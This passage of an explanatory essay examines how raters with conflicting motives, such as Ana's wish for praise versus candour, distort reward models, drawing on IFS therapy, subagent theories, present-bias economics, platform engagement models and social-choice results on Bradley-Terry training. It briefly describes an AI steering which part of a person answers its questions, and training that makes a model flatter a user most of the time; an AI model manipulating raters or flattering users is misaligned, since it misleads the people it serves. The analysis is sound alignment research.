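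Patients reported the outcomes that improved, while rheumatologists who didn't know which patients had received the therapy scored disease activity. The comparison was also uneven because the therapy group received nine months of attention and company, which might help people with a painful illness whatever the theory behind the therapy. Schwartz was one of the researchers.

A newer trial dealt with that second problem. *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment* (Joss, Comeau and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 60 patients with posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD) to an IFS program or to nature-based stress reduction, each with 16 weekly group sessions and eight individual ones. According to the trial registration copied by Syfrah, the researchers intended the nature program as an "attention placebo", which provides the same contact without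 the ingredient under test. PTSD symptoms fell substantially in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The IFS patients came to more sessions and were more satisfied. With 30 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either treatment, but it gives no sign that working with parts reduced symptoms more. According to IFS Institute's *New Research Milestone*, the institute's nonprofit partner paid for the trial and the research team worked independently.

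The other recent PTSD studies had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many patients would have improved anyway. Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues (2025), in *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention*, treated ten adults who also had a substance use disorder. Ally, Veltz and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems*, enrolled 30 patients, and 24 completed the study. Symptoms fell by about 0.6 standard deviations, and patients who gained the most compassion and distance from their own thoughts tended to improve most.

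A 2025 scoping review in the journal *Clinical Psychologist* judged IFS a "promising therapeutic approach", according to the encyclopedia entry *Internal Family Systems Model*. Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene (2024), in *Internal Family Systems*, are more worried. They counted 45,764 therapists who mentioned IFS in one online directory and argue that its use has grown faster than the evidence for it. They fear that encouraging people with psychotic symptoms to split themselves into parts could disorganize them further, and they note that former clients have sued practitioners over false memories. The American Psychological Association told McAllen that it would need to see much more research before it could recommend IFS for PTSD.

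### Would success show that parts exist?

Schwartz means his theory literally. McAllen quotes his insistence that parts "are not imaginary products or symbols of your psyche", nor simply metaphors. Even a large, well-controlled trial in favor of IFS wouldn't settle whether he is right, because the therapy could work by teaching clients to see a thought as a thought or to be kinder to themselves. Ally and colleagues measured both in 2026, using questionnaires that other researchers had developed for mindfulness training, but none of these tested whether a patient had parts. Schwartz himself invites readers to notice how much easier it is to admit a shameful feeling with the words "part of me feels", and that wording can help even if there is no inner person who has the feeling. Failed trials wouldn't refute the theory either, since people might have parts that talking does nothing to heal.

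A developer interpreting ratings needs to assume much less than Schwartz claims. It would be enough if a rater's approval changed predictably under some condition, such as having just felt criticized, and she judged differently once the condition passed. That could happen whether she has an inner family or simply has moods.

### People as subagents

Some AI alignment researchers have taken up the idea in a more mechanical form, in which a person consists of subagents, simpler systems that each pursue a goal. Jan Kulveit arrives there from a theory of the brain called predictive processing. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense, and it acts to make some of those predictions come true. Kulveit guesses that motives come from subprograms that each track something, such as hunger or social status, and signal an error when it strays from the desired level. He suspects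 that utility functions describe these subsystems better than they describe whole people. (A utility function assigns every outcome a number, and the agent tries to get the highest.)

How could the subsystems have clear preferences and the person not? Suppose that three subsystems have equal influence over Ana's choices:

| Subsystem | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks comfort | praise | mixed | candid |
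| Seeks usable comments, gently put | mixed | candid | praise |
| Seeks a clear verdict | candid | praise | mixed |

If a majority of Ana's subsystems decides, she picks praise over the mixed answer, the mixed answer over the candid one, and the candid answer over praise. No scores can reproduce this cycle, because each answer would need a higher score than the next. If one randomly chosen subsystem decides instead, she makes each of those choices two-thirds of the time. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which is also what it would predict if Ana had no preference.

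Like Sen, Kulveit uses the prisoner's dilemma as an illustration, but in his version the game is repeated. If both players keep confessing, the pair behaves like a single agent with very strange preferences. He adds that people look like utility maximizers when one subsystem dominates or when the subsystems strike a bargain, which he expects mostly in narrow domains such as trading money for stocks. He calls the model a best guess and says he has no formal training in cognitive neuroscience.

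Two of his warnings apply directly to ratings. An AI system that asks people what they want can influence which subsystem answers by choosing its questions, which gives it considerable power over the answer. And if the system learns only from the part of the mind that narrates and justifies, it may learn social norms, such as those Ana's teachers taught her, more than the person's own values.

Kaj Sotala dismissed IFS as nonsense when he first read about it, but later wrote a series of essays that included an attempt to rebuild it without any inner people. He imagines a robot that learns by trial and error but must avoid certain errors, like touching a hot stove. It stores memories of what came before each disaster and uses them to trigger an alarm. Subprograms called managers learn which actions would set off the alarm and block them, while others called firefighters get the robot away once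 the alarm has sounded. Both can go wrong because they learn to silence the alarm, which isn't the same as avoiding danger. For example, the robot may stop thinking about the stove even though it still needs to make breakfast. On this account, Ana's relieved click silences the shame but leaves the middle of her draft unchanged.

The robot acts by a kind of lottery. Subprograms cast votes for possible actions, and the chance of an action coming up is its share of the votes. If one draw settled each rating, and v stands for the number of votes an answer receives, then

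P(praise) = v(praise) / (v(praise) + v(mixed)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ln v(praise) − ln v(mixed))))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of the votes as the score. With 73 votes for praise and 27 for the mixed answer, the scores differ by about 1, as in the earlier example of a hundred choices. As long as each answer draws the same votes whatever its rival, the formula fits even a divided mind perfectly. So a good fit is no evidence that raters have one settled preference, and the score may just measure the relative strength of their competing parts.

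Sotala's robot also has a narrating subprogram, which has access to what the robot did but not to which subprograms voted for it, and which produces a story about a single "I". If people are like this, Ana's explanation of her click may be a plausible reconstruction. The Self also becomes less mysterious, because it is how the mind works when no alarm is overriding the rest. Sotala offers this as a reason to think that something like IFS could be true, and supports it mainly with his own experience and that of people he knows.

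One proposal for deciding what the whole person wants is to count something as genuinely wanted if she says beforehand that she wants it and would predictably say afterward that she had wanted it. This sensibly filters out any part that is active only briefly. Ana's taste for praise fails the test because she disowns that taste beforehand. Candor passes if she is still glad of it once the sting fades. But a manager that never relaxes would influence both answers, so the voice of Ana's teachers passes as well. The test also excludes good surprises, which people didn't want until they had them.

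The same writer considers asking how all the other subagents would feel if one got its way, and perhaps ignoring any that score badly. But he notes that sex, ambition and competitiveness might all lose such a vote, and few people want a life without them.

### One mind with inconsistent preferences

Another writer in the same circle argues that there are no subagents to consult. For about twenty years he felt like a rider struggling to steer an elephant, then came to see his mind as a single process with preferences that partly agree and partly conflict. He compares subagents to the masks of improvised theater. An actor who puts on a mask "becomes" its character because the mask lets some of the actor's preferences through and holds back the rest. On this view, talking to one's parts can be useful, just as epicycles, the extra circles in ancient models of planetary orbits, gave good predictions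 without describing how planets move.

Even if this is right, a rating would still depend on which preferences were active at the time. But each side of Ana would no longer count as a party with its own interests, which an AI developer might have a duty to consider.

A more pointed objection is that asking about a part creates it. A person asked to speak as her inner critic can improvise one, and therapists who work with quite different sets of parts all seem to get coherent answers. McAllen saw how this might happen when she told Schwartz that she was skeptical of IFS and he suggested that she find the skepticism in her body. She named her left abdomen, where she was feeling everything after recent surgery, and he began addressing it as her skeptical part, but no answer came. The exchange also shows how easily a therapist using IFS can treat criticism of the theory as a symptom.

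Suggestion can't easily explain everything, though. Schwartz says his clients were describing quarreling voices before he had a theory about them, although he is the one who built the theory. People can also be in conflict without hearing voices. Sotala says his own parts feel more like bodily sensations and "shards of desire" than like characters.

A critic of Sotala's model thinks ordinary reinforcement explains most of what firefighters supposedly do. Drinkers feel better the moment they decide to drink, and the harm comes later, so the habit grows without any part of the mind trying to protect them. Ana's click could work the same way: the compliment is pleasant now, and the weak middle won't trouble her until next week. If a firefighter is responsible, she should favor praise mainly after something has upset her, whereas if praise is simply an immediate pleasure, she should favor it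 on good days too.

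## Why do people choose what they wish they did not?

If Ana clicks simply because the compliment is pleasant now, economists would say she has a self-control problem. In 1956, Robert Strotz suggested that people are born with a tendency to overvalue what they can have immediately. Smokers who want to quit keep putting it off, and some drinkers take Antabuse, a drug that makes them sick if they drink. The standard theory did not account for such behavior, because it assumed that people discount the future at a constant rate. Someone who does that never abandons a plan merely because the time has come to carry it out.

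Economists have since built several models of self-control. These models differ in where they place the conflict, which affects what a choice or a rating can reveal.

### A planner and a doer

In 1981, Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed that a person has two selves at once. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Richard Thaler's Contributions to Behavioral Economics* (2017) describes them as a planner who cares about the person's whole life and a doer who cares only about the present. The planner can restrain the doer through willpower, which is unpleasant to use, or through rules that leave the doer less to decide, such as never shopping while hungry. Thaler and Shefrin analyzed the pair much as economists analyze an employer and an employee with different aims.

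Ana's planner wants a good draft, and her doer wants the compliment. She could make herself read every candid answer to the end, which takes effort each time, or tell the assistant once to leave out compliments. The model predicts that such rules change what people do even if they could have managed without them. For example, it predicts that a compulsory pension plan raises people's total savings because saving through it takes no willpower, and later research supports this prediction.

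The doer is simpler than any part in Schwartz's theory, since it has no fears, no history and no protective role. But willpower takes effort in the model, so a person's self-control can vary. If resisting praise takes Ana more effort after a bad day, her clicks may vary even though her planner's preferences stay the same.

### Present bias

David Laibson's model needs only one self at a time. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), gives a plan the following value, as seen from today:

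u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is what the person gets today, u₁ is what she gets tomorrow, and so on. The factor δ is ordinary discounting, which applies again for each further day. The factor β, between 0 and 1, applies once to everything that isn't immediate. (It has nothing to do with the β that limits how far a language model drifts in training.)

Suppose Ana can have praise worth 5 today or a better draft worth 8 tomorrow. Let β be 0.6, the value in one of Laibson's graphs, and let δ be 1, so there is no other discounting. Today, she values tomorrow's draft at 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, so she takes the praise. If she decides a week ahead, both rewards are in the future, so β reduces them to 3 and 4.8, and she prefers the draft. When the day comes, she reverses her plan, although she has learned nothing new.

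Constant discounting can't produce this reversal, however impatient the person is. If Ana multiplied by 0.6 for every day of delay, she would still take 5 today over 8 tomorrow. A week earlier, the two would be worth 0.140 and 0.134 to her, so she would already plan to take the 5, and she would keep to that plan.

The reversal also requires that the later benefit not be much larger than the immediate one. In this example, it happens only if β is below 5/8, or 0.625. With β at 0.7, tomorrow's 8 counts as 5.6, so Ana waits for it.

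Laibson treats a person as a series of selves, one for each period, who each try to constrain the later ones. Someone who foresees that her preferences will reverse has a reason to put her money where she can't easily spend it. Laibson notes that in 1994 over two-thirds of American households' domestic assets were hard to spend, such as pensions and houses, though people also have other reasons to own a house.

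A week ahead, Ana wants her later self not to act on the taste for praise. This is close to Frankfurt's second-order volition, but it follows from timing alone and doesn't require her to have an opinion about her own character. The desire disappears on the day, when the Ana in this model prefers 5 now to 8 tomorrow and takes the 5 without a struggle. If the real Ana winces as she clicks, present bias can't be the whole explanation.

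### When a smaller menu is better

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, model the struggle itself. In their example, a woman prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger when she thinks about it in the morning, but she knows that she will crave the hamburger at noon. She can choose a vegetarian restaurant, where nobody will offer her one. She can also go somewhere that serves both and resist, which is unpleasant. Their theory therefore assigns a value to whole menus:

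Value of a menu = highest (u + t) on the menu − highest t on the menu

Each option has a value u, which is how good it is for the person choosing when it is the only one available, and a value t, which is how tempting it is. She picks the option with the highest u + t. If a different option is the most tempting, resisting it makes her worse off by the difference in t between the two.

Suppose the candid answer has a u of 8 and a t of 1, while the praising answer has a u of 5 and a t of 3. If Ana can get only the candid answer, her menu is worth 8 + 1 − 1 = 8. If she can get either, she still picks the candid one, by 9 to 8, but the menu is worth only 9 − 3 = 6, because having to resist the praise lowers its value by 2. A menu with only praise is worth 5. If the praise had a t of 5, she would give in, by 10 to 9, and the menu with both answers would also be worth 5.

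So removing an option can help even someone who never chooses it. A reward model trained on Ana's choice would correctly learn that she prefers the candid answer, but not that she would rather not have been offered the praise. A side-by-side comparison always offers the praise, because she has to see both answers to compare them.

The formula assumes that only the most tempting option on a menu matters. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations might add up instead, or that people might be tempted at random. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that one of the axioms behind the formula rules out plausible forms of temptation.

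The theories also differ on what would make Ana better off. In models like Laibson's, her preferences change over time, so removing the praise helps the earlier Ana and frustrates the later one. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that economists can then call a change a clear improvement only if every self gains from it. In their theory, her preferences stay the same, so she is clearly better off without the temptation. But if she can't resist at all, both kinds of theory predict the same behavior, so a developer can't tell from watching her give in whether removing the praise would clearly make her better off.

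### Films for tonight and films for later

The best-known evidence for present bias in choices that don't involve money comes from an experiment with films. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had people choose among 24 videos, some light, like *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, and others serious, like *Schindler's List*. *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, a set of lecture slides by Laibson (2010), reports that 66% picked a light film for that same night, 37% for the next Wednesday, and 29% for the Wednesday after that.

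Laibson shows how present bias could lead people to choose what they wish they did not. Suppose a comedy gives 7 units of enjoyment at once, while a serious film gives 4 at once and 4 later. Let β, the weight a person gives to later enjoyment relative to immediate enjoyment, be 0.5. When choosing for tonight, the person prefers the comedy by 7 to 6, because the later 4 units count as only 2. When choosing for next week, the person prefers the serious film by 4 to 3.5, because all the enjoyment is in the future and β halves both totals.

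The slides report a similar pattern with snacks, where 74% of people chose fruit over chocolate for the following week but 70% chose chocolate for the same day. Neither result proves that anyone regretted the comedy or the chocolate. People who choose for several evenings at once may want variety, an effect that Read and colleagues studied alongside immediacy. They may also know that they are tired tonight but not how they will feel on Wednesday.

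Outside the laboratory, the pattern is much weaker. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) studied four months of records from Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by mail. The records covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals. Customers kept a ranked list of films they wanted, held three at a time, and paid no late fees.

They also needed to know which films people felt they should watch and which they wanted to watch. They had 145 volunteers rate films on both scales, and 500 of those films were in the Quickflix catalog. They used these ratings to predict scores for all 17,258 films in the catalog from genre, age and other features, which explained 44% of the variation among the rated films. A wartime documentary, *Kokoda Frontline*, ranked as the film people most felt they should watch.

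If customers are present-biased, they should order documentaries with good intentions and then put off watching them. The researchers found a slight tendency to do this. They estimated that the same customer would keep the documentary *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half longer than the action film *Alien vs. Predator*. They also looked at 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other. Customers returned the second film before the first 13.3% of the time when the first was the worthier one, and 11.3% of the time when it was the less worthy one.

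The difference is probably an underestimate, because in some pairs the second film arrived after the customer had watched the first. Milkman and colleagues also checked whether customers kept worthy films longer because they liked them more, and found that worthy films were, if anything, less popular. Customers delayed worthy films less as they gained experience, which suggests that the delay was a mistake rather than sensible scheduling.

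Still, the tendency is small across customers as a whole. When the researchers analyzed customers individually, 55% held worthy films longer and nearly 45% did the opposite. A developer who knew nothing about a particular user would have little basis for assuming that her choices were present-biased.

### Who pays for limits?

A stronger sign of inner conflict is that people restrict themselves at a cost. Somebody who is happy with her choices has no reason to do this. Laibson's slides collect several such studies:

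| Study | What people could choose | How many chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreaders (Ariely and Wertenbroch) | Early deadlines, with a $1 penalty for each day of delay | 37 of 51 |
| Workers on piece rates (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan) | Half pay if they missed a target, with no bonus for reaching it | 39% of the time |
| Bank clients in the Philippines (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin) | A savings account that restricted their access | 28% |
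| Smokers (Giné, Karlan and Zinman) | A deposit they lost if they failed a nicotine test after six months | 11% |

The limits often helped. In the bank study, average savings rose by 81% relative to the control group over a year, even though most clients offered the account turned it down. The smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the six-month test.

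The piece-rate workers were 11 percentage points more likely to choose the contract with the penalty if they decided the evening before. People's demand for limits can therefore depend on when someone asks, which makes this the most instructive example for anyone who wants to ask raters about their better judgment. If Ana writes her instruction to be blunt on Sunday evening, she may want bluntness more than she would on Monday with the draft open in front of her.

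People who refuse limits may also have self-control problems they don't foresee. Gym members in one study paid $75 a month and went about four times a month, which came to about $19 a visit. They could have paid $10 at the door. Perhaps they expected to go more often. But some may have bought the membership to push themselves into going, in which case the membership was a limit they set on themselves, and it failed.

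Evidence about phones and social media is more closely related to chat assistants. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) cites *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) as evidence of self-control problems with social media. It also cites that paper for the finding that people don't seem less happy when researchers induce them to stay off social media, and that some seem happier. This fits the experiment Brown described, in which most participants chose binding limits on their own screen time.

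Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman estimated β, which measures present bias, from the fact that American households save for retirement while borrowing on credit cards at an average of 14% interest. Their best estimate was 0.70, with a standard error of 0.11, so values from about 0.5 to 0.9 are compatible with the data. That range includes the 0.6 in Ana's example, but also 0.7, at which she would have waited. Many other estimates come from asking people to choose between sums of money now and later. Laibson lists several problems with that method, including that participants may doubt that the later payment will arrive. None of these estimates is based on how people weigh a compliment against a better draft.

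### More use, less benefit

Kleinberg and colleagues ask what happens when a company tries to please tempted people but can observe only what they do. They imagine a party guest who has absentmindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. The researchers assume an online platform that, like the host, wants only to benefit its users but goes wrong because it treats their behavior as a direct sign of what they want.

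In their model, a user views one item after another, such as short videos. She has an impulsive side, system 1, and a forward-looking side, system 2. Four quantities matter:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, as long as she still has an interest in seeing more.
- W is what she could get from doing something else in the time an item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still has something to gain from another. With probability 1 − q she has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to system 2.
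- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. If it does, she goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The researchers call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. Until system 2 has had enough, the user views 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. She would then like to leave, but she stays until an item fails to hook system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W because she could have been doing something else. Adding the phases together gives:

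Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p), or 0 if she stays away

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p), or 0 if she stays away

A user's system 2 decides whether she visits at all, taking into account how system 1 behaves. If the expected utility of a visit is negative, she doesn't visit.

Suppose W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.8. The user then wants 5 items per visit and gains 1 from each. If the platform makes its items more moreish and changes nothing else, the results are:

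| p | Items per visit | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

The platform sees only the middle column, which looks like steady progress. If p rises any further, a visit has negative value for the user, who stops coming, so sessions drop from 10 items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the longest sessions always occur exactly where the user gets no benefit. They compare the sudden drop to heavy users announcing that they are deleting their accounts.

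Longer sessions can also mean that the user is better off. If p stays at 0 and the platform raises q from 0.8 to 0.9 by offering more that is worth seeing, the user also views 10 items per visit, but her utility is 10 instead of 0. The average session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't use it to tell whether the user benefits a great deal or not at all.

Moreishness is not always bad, because the items that hook people may also be better. Suppose that v rises with p, from 2 when p is 0 toward 2.8 as p approaches 1. Utility then climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and sessions average nearly 14 items. A platform that stopped at 0.5 would serve its users better than one that avoided everything tempting, but a platform guided by session length would have no reason to stop there.

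Even without temptation, the platform can waste a user's time by stretching out its content. The researchers mention a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. The user's desire to keep watching comes from System 2, because she hasn't yet learned what she came to learn.

These results depend on whose utility counts. Kleinberg and colleagues say that one could describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they treat system 2's as the "actual" ones and give no weight to any pleasure system 1 takes in the extra items. If we counted that pleasure, and it were worth 1 per item, it would offset what the user loses by staying. She would then get 5 from a visit whatever the value of p, though her behavior would be the same. The model can't show that the forward-looking self deserves priority, which is a moral question, because it assumes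 so from the start.

### Is a rating more like a choice or a judgment?

As part of the solution, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms survey users after a session and treat the answers as a possibly noisy measure of utility. If satisfaction falls as sessions get longer, the platform should rely less on session length. On this view, Ana's thumbs-up seems to be the kind of feedback the platforms lack.

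*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) takes a more cautious position. In its model, each item has some lasting value, called enrichment, and some immediate appeal, called temptation. People choose and rate items according to a weighted average of the two. The paper assumes that enrichment gets more weight in ratings than in choices, because rating usually involves more reflection, but temptation can still sway ratings in the model.

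How much this helps depends on the weights. Suppose the candid answer scores 8 for lasting value and 1 for temptation, while the praising answer scores 5 and 9. If Ana chooses with a weight of 0.3 on lasting value and 0.7 on temptation, the praising answer scores higher, by 7.8 to 3.1. If she rates with a weight of 0.6 on lasting value, it still scores higher, by 6.6 to 5.2. The candid answer gets the better rating only if that weight is above about 0.73. So Ana could rate far more thoughtfully than she chooses and still put the two answers in the wrong order.

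The basic problem of the platform model also applies to training, because developers raise an observable signal in the hope of raising a benefit they can't observe. Like platforms, they can search an enormous range of outputs for whatever raises the signal. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to a host who can bioengineer chips to maximize how many the guest eats.

The formulas don't apply as easily to ratings. They describe someone who keeps going because each item draws her to the next, while a rating is usually a single judgment of a single answer. A user who has had enough of a platform leaves, and the company can take that as a warning. A paid annotator who dislikes flattery gives no such warning, because she keeps rating as long as the job lasts.

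In Laibson's model, an option is tempting because choosing it brings something pleasant right away. But Ana has already read the compliment by the time she clicks the thumbs-up, and clicking won't let her enjoy it again. At most, the click makes later answers more like this one. She is like someone picking a film for next Wednesday, so present bias gives her no reason to vote for praise. If she does so anyway, she may be using the button to say thank you, or her pleasure may have made her think better of the answer, as Watson said desires can.

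If the conversation continues from the answer she picks, her rating also decides how she spends the next hour. Picking the candid answer means starting on the middle section now, while picking the praise lets her put it off until tomorrow. She is still judging which answer is better, but present bias could affect her rating just as it affects the choice of a film for tonight.

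## What does a reward model learn from a divided rater?

Suppose Ana's ratings depend on whether she is seeking praise or thinking about what the draft needs. The developer receives ratings from both states with nothing to tell them apart. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rating but isn't among the reward model's inputs. Its examples include the day of the week, the rater's identity, the criterion applied, and errors of judgment. Ana's state fits this definition whether it comes from parts, present bias or ordinary moods.

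A reward model gives each answer one score, so it has to combine the two states. Developers rarely choose a rule for this, but the training method contains one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule.

### Why training works like an election

An answer's Borda count is the average chance that raters choose it over another answer. If they choose it over one alternative 70% of the time and over the only other alternative 50% of the time, its Borda count is 0.6.

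To see why training arrives at this, imagine raising one answer's score a little. The reward model now predicts more wins for that answer, which lowers the penalty on comparisons the answer won and raises it on those it lost. Training settles where the two effects cancel. With the Bradley-Terry formula, they cancel exactly when the answer's predicted wins match its actual wins. If raters compare all pairs equally often, this means that for every answer a:

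average over rivals b of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = average over rivals b of the share of ratings that chose a over b

The right side is the Borda count. If every answer also faces itself, and this counts as half a win on both sides, then all answers face the same opponents. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against each opponent, so its predicted average is higher, and therefore so is its Borda count.

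*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo; Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. The ranking result is exact only with unlimited ratings and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models learn from few comparisons and have to generalize across prompts, so the result holds only approximately for them.

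### Ana's election

Suppose Ana is seeking praise in 60% of her ratings and reflective in 40%. The table gives the value of each answer to her in each state, on a scale where 1 is best. She always picks the answer with the higher value in her current state.

| | Praising | Mixed | Candid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value when seeking praise (60%) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Value when reflective (40%) | −1 | 0.8 | 1 |
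| Average value | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| Borda count | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The rater picks the praising answer over each of the others 60% of the time, and the mixed answer over the candid one 60% of the time. The average win rates are therefore 60% for the praising answer, 50% for the mixed one and 40% for the candid one. Training favors praise, although praise has the lowest average value and the mixed answer has the highest.

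The best-fitting scores are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. If the language model initially gives each answer equally often, its answers to Ana have an average value of 0.51. Training on these scores lowers that average to 0.47 when β, the setting that limits drift, is 1. When β is 0.1, the model praises her 93% of the time and the average drops to 0.24. Ana would have been better off if the developer had discarded her ratings, even though she rated honestly every time.

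A simpler way to get the same Borda counts is to give the top answer in each state 1 point, the middle one half a point and the bottom one nothing, then average the points across states, weighted by how often Ana rates in each. A state's weight depends only on how often she rates in it, so the reward model misses how much is at stake and whether she endorses the state. If reflective Ana valued the praising answer at −100 instead of −1, she would still rank it last, and every rating would be the same. The ratings would also be the same if she regarded her praise-seeking state as an affliction. Even the time she spends in each state doesn't matter directly. If she is reflective most of the day but mainly rates answers when she is seeking praise, the praise-seeking state counts more.

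The mixed answer can't win the Borda count, whatever the share of ratings from each state. If q is the share from the praise-seeking state, the counts are q for praise, 0.5 for the mixed answer and 1 − q for candor. The reward model therefore ranks praise first when q is above 50% and candor first when it is below. By average value, however, the mixed answer is best whenever q is between 25% and 90%.

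### When are the averages safe?

Training doesn't always go wrong like this. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that training ranks answers by average value if hidden context shifts each answer's value independently, the shifts are drawn from the same distribution, and a mild further condition holds. Shifts like these describe a careless rater fairly well, since her slips are as likely to help one answer as another, but they don't describe Ana. Her state doesn't change the value of the mixed answer, but it moves the value of the praising answer by 2 and the value of the candid answer in the opposite direction.

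A better formula wouldn't solve the problem if it still used only comparisons. Suppose Ben has the same two states as Ana, in the same proportions and with the same values, except that praise is still worth 0.7 to him when he is reflective. He ranks the answers exactly as Ana does in each state, so his ratings match hers. But for him the praising answer has the highest average value, 0.88. Any method that uses only their choices must treat Ana and Ben alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. The researchers prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no method recovers the ranking by average value in every case. This is one reason they propose reward models that output a range of possible scores instead of a single score.

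They also looked at a mixture of standards in real ratings. In a dataset from Anthropic, raters judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained ordinary reward models on each half and on both together. They then tested them with jailbreaks, prompts that people had written to trick chatbots into harmful answers:

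| Ratings used in training | Prompts where the harmful answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% |
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% |
| Both | 25.1% |

These raters were following two sets of instructions and weren't necessarily divided themselves. But like Ana's developer, the combined reward model received choices without the standard behind each one. Its results fell between those of the other two models, so it scored the harmful answer higher far more often than raters concerned about harm would have wanted.

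### Is 1 in one state worth 1 in the other?

The claim that the mixed answer is best for Ana depends on adding up values from different states. Suppose her reflective values should count for only a tenth as much, because she feels little when calm. The averages become 0.56 for praise, 0.51 for the mixed answer and 0.16 for candor, so praise is best. We can't tell from the ratings which scale is right.

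Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, deny that there is a right scale. They treat a person as the product of many influences, such as the groups she belongs to, and argue that these influences produce a ranking of options but no numerical values. Someone might belong to a whiskey club with strong opinions about which Scotch is better, and also to a community that forbids alcohol and has no opinion on the question. Leibo and colleagues see no way to build one set of utilities that covers both perspectives, and hold that people follow one in some settings and the other elsewhere.

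That may be true of whiskey, but people do seem to compare how things matter to them across their own moods. Ana can remember how much a harsh comment hurt and how glad she was a week later that she had fixed the middle section, and decide that the hurt was worth it. But her mood when she decides may bias her, making her underrate the hurt if she is reflective or the draft if she is hurt. So the average values in the table are an assumption about Ana that a developer who used them would have to defend. The Borda count doesn't avoid the problem by ignoring intensity, because it gives a mild preference the same weight as a desperate one.

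### Voting theory inside one person

If Ana's states are voters, election theory applies to her. *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) was an early step toward treating individuals this way. It argued that people who judge options by several criteria can be expected to have circular preferences, and cited experimental evidence that some do. The earlier vote among Ana's three subsystems, which no set of scores could represent, produced a circular preference of this kind.

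Leibo and colleagues describe another way that preferences can form a circle. A person planning a vacation picks the beach over the mountains because that pair makes her think about her health, the mountains over a foreign city because that pair appeals to her sense of adventure, and the city over the beach because that pair makes her think about learning. The options she is offered determine which of her values she uses to choose. Something similar could happen to Ana. If seeing a candid answer always put her in her praise-seeking state, the candid answer would lose every comparison, because she would never judge it in the state in which she values candor. The calculation above assumes that her state doesn't depend on the pair in front of her.

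Researchers disagree about how often people really have circular preferences, because choices that look circular can also come from preferences that are consistent at any one time but change between choices.

The best-known result about elections came from the economist Kenneth Arrow in the early 1950s. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out what he asked of a voting rule:

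- It should turn any collection of individual rankings into a complete and consistent group ranking.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group should too.
- The group's preference between A and B should depend only on how individuals rank those two, and not on any third option.

Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, only a dictatorship satisfies all these conditions, with one voter's preferences prevailing whatever the others want. Leibo and colleagues apply the theorem to the self. A person ruled by one influence in every situation would be a fanatic. Everyone else must violate some other condition, which they find unsurprising because people's choices often change when an irrelevant option appears.

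A reward model breaks the third condition. Suppose the developer adds a clumsier version of the mixed answer, worth 0.7 to Ana in both states. It always loses to the original mixed answer, beats praise when she is reflective, and beats candor when she is seeking praise. The original's Borda count rises from 0.5 to 0.67, while praise's stays at 0.6. Training now favors the original mixed answer over praise, though Ana's view of either answer hasn't changed.

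The result is good for Ana, but it depends on which candidate answers happen to be included. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers get candidates from language models, which often produce several versions of the same answer, so the mix partly reflects what the model tends to produce. They also note that the Borda count tends to favor compromises that nobody strongly objects to. In Ana's case, the compromise wins only if the candidates include enough worse answers for it to beat.

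Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which makes the problem worse. If all raters were divided as Ana is, about 60% would choose the praising answer over either of the others, and the vote would discard the remaining 40% of choices. The praise-seeking state would then be a dictator in Arrow's sense, and adding a clumsier mixed answer would no longer help.

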